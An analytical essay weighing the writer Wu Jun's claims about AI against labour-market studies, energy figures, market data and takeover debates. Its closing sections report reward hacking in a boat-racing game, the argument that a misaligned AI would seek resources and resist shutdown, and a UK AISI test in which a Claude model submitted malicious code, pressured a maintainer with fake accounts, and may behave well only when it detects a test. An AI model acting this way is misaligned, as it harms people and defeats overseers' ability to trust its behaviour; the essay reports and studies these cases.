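Workplace evidence mostly contradicts one possible reading of the 2% claim, that AI will reward a few highly skilled people and make everyone else's skills worthless. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30% for the newest and least skilled agents, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their quality slipped a little. The model had learned from the chats of the most successful agents, so its suggestions passed their habits on to beginners. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents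 with more than six months' experience without it.

Running a business may be different. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser they could message on their phones. With the adviser, owners who were already doing well did about 15% better, and those who were doing badly did about 8% worse. On average there was no effect. The weaker owners tended to ask about harder problems, on which the adviser was less useful. This study is closer to what Wu describes, since he has founders and managers in mind more often than call-centre staff.

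Both studies measure people who already have work, but the clearest damage so far is to people trying to find it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do and tracked employment by age. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6% to 9%. To account for companies that were shrinking for other reasons, the study also compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same company, and found a relative fall of 13% for the young workers. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work, and hardly appeared where they use it to assist.

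AI may not be the whole cause, because interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology companies and computing jobs, which makes AI a more likely explanation but doesn't prove it. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no such effect on average in Denmark. It linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and could rule out an average change of more than 1% in either by the end of 2024. Both results can be true if employers keep their staff and stop hiring beginners. The American gap may have grown since. In August 2026 the AI researcher Andrew Ng (吴恩达) said employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 19% below trend, according to a Chinese summary of an interview.

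Ng doesn't expect mass unemployment. He argues that AI might do 30% to 40% of the tasks in many jobs, which makes the rest more valuable because the job needs both. Whether this protects jobs depends on demand. If AI takes over 35% of a job at almost no cost, one person can do the work of 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54 people. The employer then needs as many staff as before only if customers want 54% more of the product. That is plausible for software, which people keep finding new uses for, but much less so for payroll processing. AI's share of the job also may not stay at 35%. Ng sells courses in AI skills, so he has much the same interest in the question as Wu.

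Direct job losses remain small. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in a normal month. The bank also estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. The layoff count relies on company announcements, so it may include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway, and it leaves out graduates who were never hired. Even so, the losses are far smaller than they would be if 98% of people were losing out. Most experienced workers in exposed jobs have kept them, and the people worst hit are the young, whom Wu considers best placed to catch a wave.

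### Who owns the machines

Wu's claim looks stronger when it is about ownership. One reader of the Taiwanese edition notes that its later chapters describe how Google, Facebook and Amazon turned their stores of data into a nearly insurmountable lead. Shareholders in such companies gain whether or not they can use the technology. The Warriors are a smaller example. Any coach could learn to value long-range shots, but the whole rise in the team's value went to its owners. Lacob's group paid $450 million for the team in 2010, and Forbes valued it at $8.8 billion in 2024. Statistics explain only part of that rise, because every team in the league became more valuable in those years.

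In the United States, the richest 10% of households hold almost nine-tenths of all shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half hold about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve. Workers' share of American business output fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the government's records began in 1947. AI can't have caused most of that fall, which started around 2000. But if machines take over more of the work, their owners will receive more of the income, and skill alone won't give anyone else a share of it. More than 2% of people would still gain, though the largest gains would go to fewer people.

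Feng Ji, who produced the Chinese video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, made this argument in a November 2026 essay. He writes in 凤凰网's *冯骥发8000字长文谈AI* (2026) that intelligence used to be inseparable from the person who had it, so an employer had to hire the person, but now capital can buy it wholesale for the price of electricity. He also doubts that learning the tools offers much protection, because the next model or two may absorb the skills of a new job such as managing AI agents. That is a serious problem for Wu's advice, since someone who catches the wave by mastering this year's tools may have to start again with new ones next year.

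Feng proposes taking part of the extra wealth that AI creates by replacing workers and sharing it equally among everyone. Caixin Global's *Preparing for the Inevitable Shock of AI* (2026) describes a more conventional proposal, by a commentator named Luo, to tax the excess profits of AI monopolies and give tax breaks to companies that raise efficiency without cutting staff. Both plans would be hard to administer, since a tax office would have to work out which profits came from AI, but they could help people who never make it into the top 2%.

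## Why does Wu Jun say that neither ChatGPT nor a machine takeover should be feared?

Wu gave his fullest answer to the fear of ChatGPT in a livestream on 3 April 2023, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot. He told viewers to treat it as a tool, keep working hard, and watch out for people trying to make money from the hype. Three machine-made English summaries of the talk, by dbaplus Community, 21CTO and Programmer DD (*Why ChatGPT Sparks Panic and What Its Real Technical Foundations Are*), present the same argument but differ on some numbers. For example, Programmer DD says Wu's own language model from the 1990s had 2,000 parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), while the other two say it had six million.

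### An eclipse in Jamaica

Wu explained the panic over ChatGPT with a story about Christopher Columbus. In 1504 Columbus and his crew were stuck in Jamaica, and the islanders had grown tired of feeding them. He knew from an almanac that a lunar eclipse was coming, so he told the islanders that his god was angry and would take away the moon. When the moon went dark, they brought him food. Wu said that people who don't know the science behind something strange tend to see a higher power at work.

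The eclipse story is a good answer to anyone who thought ChatGPT was magic. But eclipses are harmless, and knowing how a machine works doesn't show that it is harmless too. Some of those worried in 2023 also knew the science as well as anyone. Less than two weeks earlier, Yoshua Bengio, who led the work on one of the first neural language models, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That letter also makes it hard to accept Wu's remark that Americans had largely stopped talking about ChatGPT, while China was overexcited about it as it had been about blockchain and the metaverse.

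### Was ChatGPT new?

Wu mainly argued that ChatGPT is not a revolution, because it descends from Jelinek's language model of 1972. He attributed its large improvement over earlier models to greater computing power, more data and better training methods.

The idea is older than Wu said, since Claude Shannon was generating English-like text from the frequencies of word pairs in 1948. Many experts shared Wu's judgment at the time. Course slides from Shandong University quote Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as saying that ChatGPT was a well-assembled product but its underlying technology was not very innovative. The Fudan University philosopher Xu Yingjin (2023), in *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件*, called ChatGPT a combination of old chatbot technology and deep learning that showed no real scientific innovation. An expert in China Daily's *Is ChatGPT a high-tech breakthrough?* described it as progress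 but "not a revolution".

Predicting the next word is indeed an old goal, but ChatGPT does it with a kind of neural network that dates only from 2017, the transformer. 袁 (2024), in *ChatGPT 等大模型的语言处理机制及其理论蕴涵*, explains it for linguists. The network turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists. A step called attention then works out how relevant each earlier word is to the current one. It gives earlier word *j* the weight

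exp(q · k*ⱼ* / √d) / (the sum of the same quantity over all the words considered)

where q is a vector calculated from the current word, k*ⱼ* is one calculated from word *j*, and d is their length. If two earlier words score 2 and 0 before the exponential, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The network mixes information from the earlier words in these proportions, processes the result, and repeats the whole procedure through dozens of layers.

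A transformer can therefore match the verb to "keys" in the earlier sentence about the cabinet, whereas a model of word pairs could use only the word just before the verb, "hall".

After ChatGPT had learned to predict text, OpenAI trained it further with human feedback. People wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its own answers to the same question. A second network learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI adjusted the model to get higher scores from it. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, tested this method on versions of GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A Tsinghua University report, *大型语言模型行业图谱* (Zhu and Liu, 2024), also concludes that human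 feedback improved ChatGPT beyond what more parameters alone could do.

Wu mentions the human reviewers only in Programmer DD's summary. He could count them and the transformer as "better training methods", but the phrase would then cover most of what researchers in the field had invented over a decade. Those inventions were new even though they built on earlier work.

### The blue sky, the Tang poems and the parrot

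Wu argued that ChatGPT's abilities were not new. As evidence, he showed how Google's question-answering system, on which he had led the research, answered "why is the sky blue?" in 2014. The answer was short and correct, but the question is common and many web pages answer it. ChatGPT could also rewrite the answer for a six-year-old, take a follow-up question, and then write a program to draw the sky. The example therefore shows that part of ChatGPT's ability existed in 2014, but not how much.

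He also showed two poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, generated by a program that took a couple of days to write. It split old poems into groups of two or three characters and used a language model to pick probable sequences. A classical quatrain has four lines of five or seven characters, so a program that looks back only a few characters can write much of one before it becomes incoherent. Wu said that ChatGPT does well at weekly reports and financial articles because their format is similarly fixed. That explains the poems better than it explains ChatGPT, which by then was already writing working computer code, where a line often depends on something hundreds of lines earlier.

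Wu concluded that ChatGPT, like a parrot, assembles its answers from existing text and creates no new knowledge. This reasonably described many of its answers in 2023, but it no longer fits the best models. The proofs of 2026 include constructions that specialists had not seen before, so the models could not have copied them. Changes in training explain some of the difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model of January 2025 partly by having it attempt problems with known solutions while a program graded the results. A model trained this way can find working methods that nobody has written down, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

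### Three thousand Teslas

According to 21CTO, Wu said that training a large language model can take as much electricity as 3,000 Teslas driving 200,000 miles each. A Tesla uses about 0.25 kilowatt-hours a mile, which gives

3,000 × 200,000 × 0.25 = 150 million kilowatt-hours, or 150 gigawatt-hours.

The dbaplus Community summary has kilometres instead of miles, which would make it about 93. Miles seem more likely, since both summaries compare the figure to the cars' lifetime use and a car lasts about 200,000 miles.

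Either way the figure is far too high for ChatGPT. Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, calculated the electricity used to train GPT-3. Training took 10,000 chips 14.8 days, and each chip drew about 330 watts, which comes to 1.17 gigawatt-hours. Cooling and other overheads add a tenth, for a total of about 1.3 gigawatt-hours, or the equivalent of about 26 Teslas. Wu's figure is more than a hundred times as large.

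His figure of roughly $1 billion for the hardware also looks too high. Chips of that kind sold for around $10,000 each, so 10,000 of them would cost about $100 million. He may have been thinking of the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019.

Later models did reach the scale he described. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 310 gigawatt-hours. Wu was wrong about the chatbot his viewers were using, but right that electricity use would become a serious matter.

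### Who loses and who profits

Wu thought that ChatGPT mainly threatened people who repackage information, such as makers of short videos and writers of low-quality online content, and that people with original ideas had little to worry about. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) offered an early test of this, using data on freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork. It found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less. This supports Wu's view of which trades were at risk. But freelancers with the best records were no safer than the rest, and may even have lost more, which would be surprising if quality protected people.

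He also said that most of the money would go to those who sell computing power, because hardly anyone could afford to build a model. This was his best forecast. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, was worth about $700 billion on the day of the talk and passed $5 trillion in October 2025.

DeepSeek tested the forecast in January 2025, when it released R1, a model close to the best American ones that it had apparently trained for much less. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, a record loss of $589 billion for an American company, as Li Guojie recounts in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (李, 2025). Li thinks DeepSeek disproved the belief that AI can progress only through huge spending on computing. DeepSeek did show that more companies could build a good model than Wu expected. But Nvidia's shares recovered within months, as cheaper models led people to use them more.

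Model makers have also done better than Wu foresaw. In *追问洋流的方向* (2026), a talk at Peking University that July, An Xiaopeng put the revenue of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at $400 million in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. By June 2026, revenue was running at more than $60 billion a year. These figures are for revenue, not profit, and Anthropic pays much of the money to the companies that supply its computing power.

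### "Accept your lot"

Wu has since given more general advice. 刘 and 海盐 (2026), in *吴军：AI时代，我们该有的10个清醒认知*, describe a livestream of more than four hours in which the business writer Liu Run asked him about AI and anxiety. The article is a June 2026 repost and doesn't date the conversation. It opens with the craze for OpenClaw, nicknamed the "lobster", which is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself). People charged to install it and warned that anyone who didn't learn it would be left behind, then sold something else when interest faded. The example is Liu's, but Wu had warned about the same sort of business in 2023.

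Wu's answer to the anxiety was that most people should first accept their lot (认命), by which he meant giving up the fantasy that AI will turn them into geniuses overnight and starting from what they can do. He recommended three school subjects for the AI era. Chinese lessons teach pupils to understand others and express themselves, and mathematics teaches them to check impressive claims. The Nobel Prize fund, for example, is said to have grown 200-fold in 120 years, but that is only about 4% a year. Science teaches them to experiment. When Wu's daughter wanted to grow mushrooms on a tree stump, she first drilled just two holes to see whether it would work.

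This advice is sensible, but it differs from his advice in 2016, when he urged readers to fight for a place in the top 2%. In the later livestream, he says that about 98% of children are ordinary and that parents should admit early on that their own child is probably one of them. He now advises people to make the best of being in the 98%.

He doesn't seem to have changed his mind about the machines, whose limits were again a theme of the Hainan lecture that 新华网 reported.

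### Hype and the fall in AI shares

In the autumn of 2026 investors began to doubt the AI boom. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). Reuters reports in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors worried about how companies would pay for their AI projects and what those projects would earn. They also feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres.

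The investor Ruchir Sharma had made the case that AI is a bubble a few weeks earlier in Foreign Affairs. In the Chinese version, *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (Sharma, October 2026), he argues that share prices are too high, that people own too many of these shares, and that companies are investing and borrowing too much. He also objects to circular financing. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI start-up, and the start-up spends $8 billion of it renting the cloud company's computers, the cloud company can report its own money as $8 billion in sales. Sharma expects leases and other off-balance-sheet debts to grow by about $3 trillion over ten years, and thinks a rise in long-term interest rates could end the boom.

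This complicates Wu's forecast about who profits, because some sales of computing power depend on the sellers' own investments. But Sharma doesn't think AI is a fraud. He says it has spread faster than any innovation since the Industrial Revolution and will outlast a crash that wipes out many of some 70,000 AI start-ups. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, likewise said in *对话张亚勤* (2026) that AI is not a bubble but that AI companies have bubbles.

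Wu's comparison with blockchain and the metaverse is therefore right only about the finance. Businesses are paying Anthropic tens of billions of dollars a year for its models, and the metaverse never had customers on that scale. A fall in share prices is also weak evidence that a technology doesn't work. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the internet bubble burst in 2000, but online shopping kept growing.

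### Will machines control people?

Wu's answer to fears of an AI takeover predates ChatGPT. In its sales copy, the publisher of the Taiwanese edition of 《智能时代》 summarizes his view that machines won't control people and that only those who make the intelligent machines can. It also promises readers that the AI revolution will be a victory for humanity.

The claim fits Wu's idea of machine intelligence. If a machine only calculates, it has no ambitions, so any plan to rule over people must come from a person. The limits of computability also mean that no machine can be all-powerful.

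However, a machine can pursue a goal without wanting anything as a person does. AlphaGo presumably had no wish to beat Lee Sedol, but it chose its moves to win, and some of them surprised its makers. This becomes dangerous when the programmed goal differs slightly from the one the makers intended. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), OpenAI described a program it had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it crashed into other boats and caught fire, it scored about 20% more than human players.

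This is harmless in a game, but people who fear an AI takeover expect the same kind of mistake in systems that can plan and act in the world. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and harder to reach once the system is switched off. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to gain resources and resist correction, even if nobody had asked it to. It would only have to be better than people at achieving its goals, which doesn't require solving the halting problem.

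Paul Christiano helped develop the human-feedback training method that made ChatGPT useful. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading, as the boat did.

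A test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026 gives some support to this. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The institute says nobody came to harm. The incident doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and the model didn't try to seize lasting control of anything. But it did deceive and attack a stranger, which is hard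 to explain as what its makers wanted.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the more careful sceptics, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a capable system doesn't automatically have power, because people decide what it may control. A company can limit a system's access, monitor it and keep the means to shut it down. They also think that a system which misreads its instructions badly enough to be dangerous would fail at smaller jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. These arguments are better than Wu's because they don't depend on what machines are or whether they can want things.

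It does depend on systems behaving in trials as they would later. The British institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario but more often described it as a test. Their good behaviour may be real, or it may occur only when they detect a test. If testers can't tell which, a clean record in small jobs is weaker evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor need.

Wu thus replaces the worry about unintended goals with one about concentrated power. The second worry is reasonable, especially given his own forecast that few could afford to build models. Columbus got his food because he understood the eclipse and the islanders did not. But Wu assumes that whoever makes a machine also controls it. If he is right, laws and competition can restrain the makers as they restrain other powerful companies, but breaking up a company would do nothing about a system that the company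 itself could not control.
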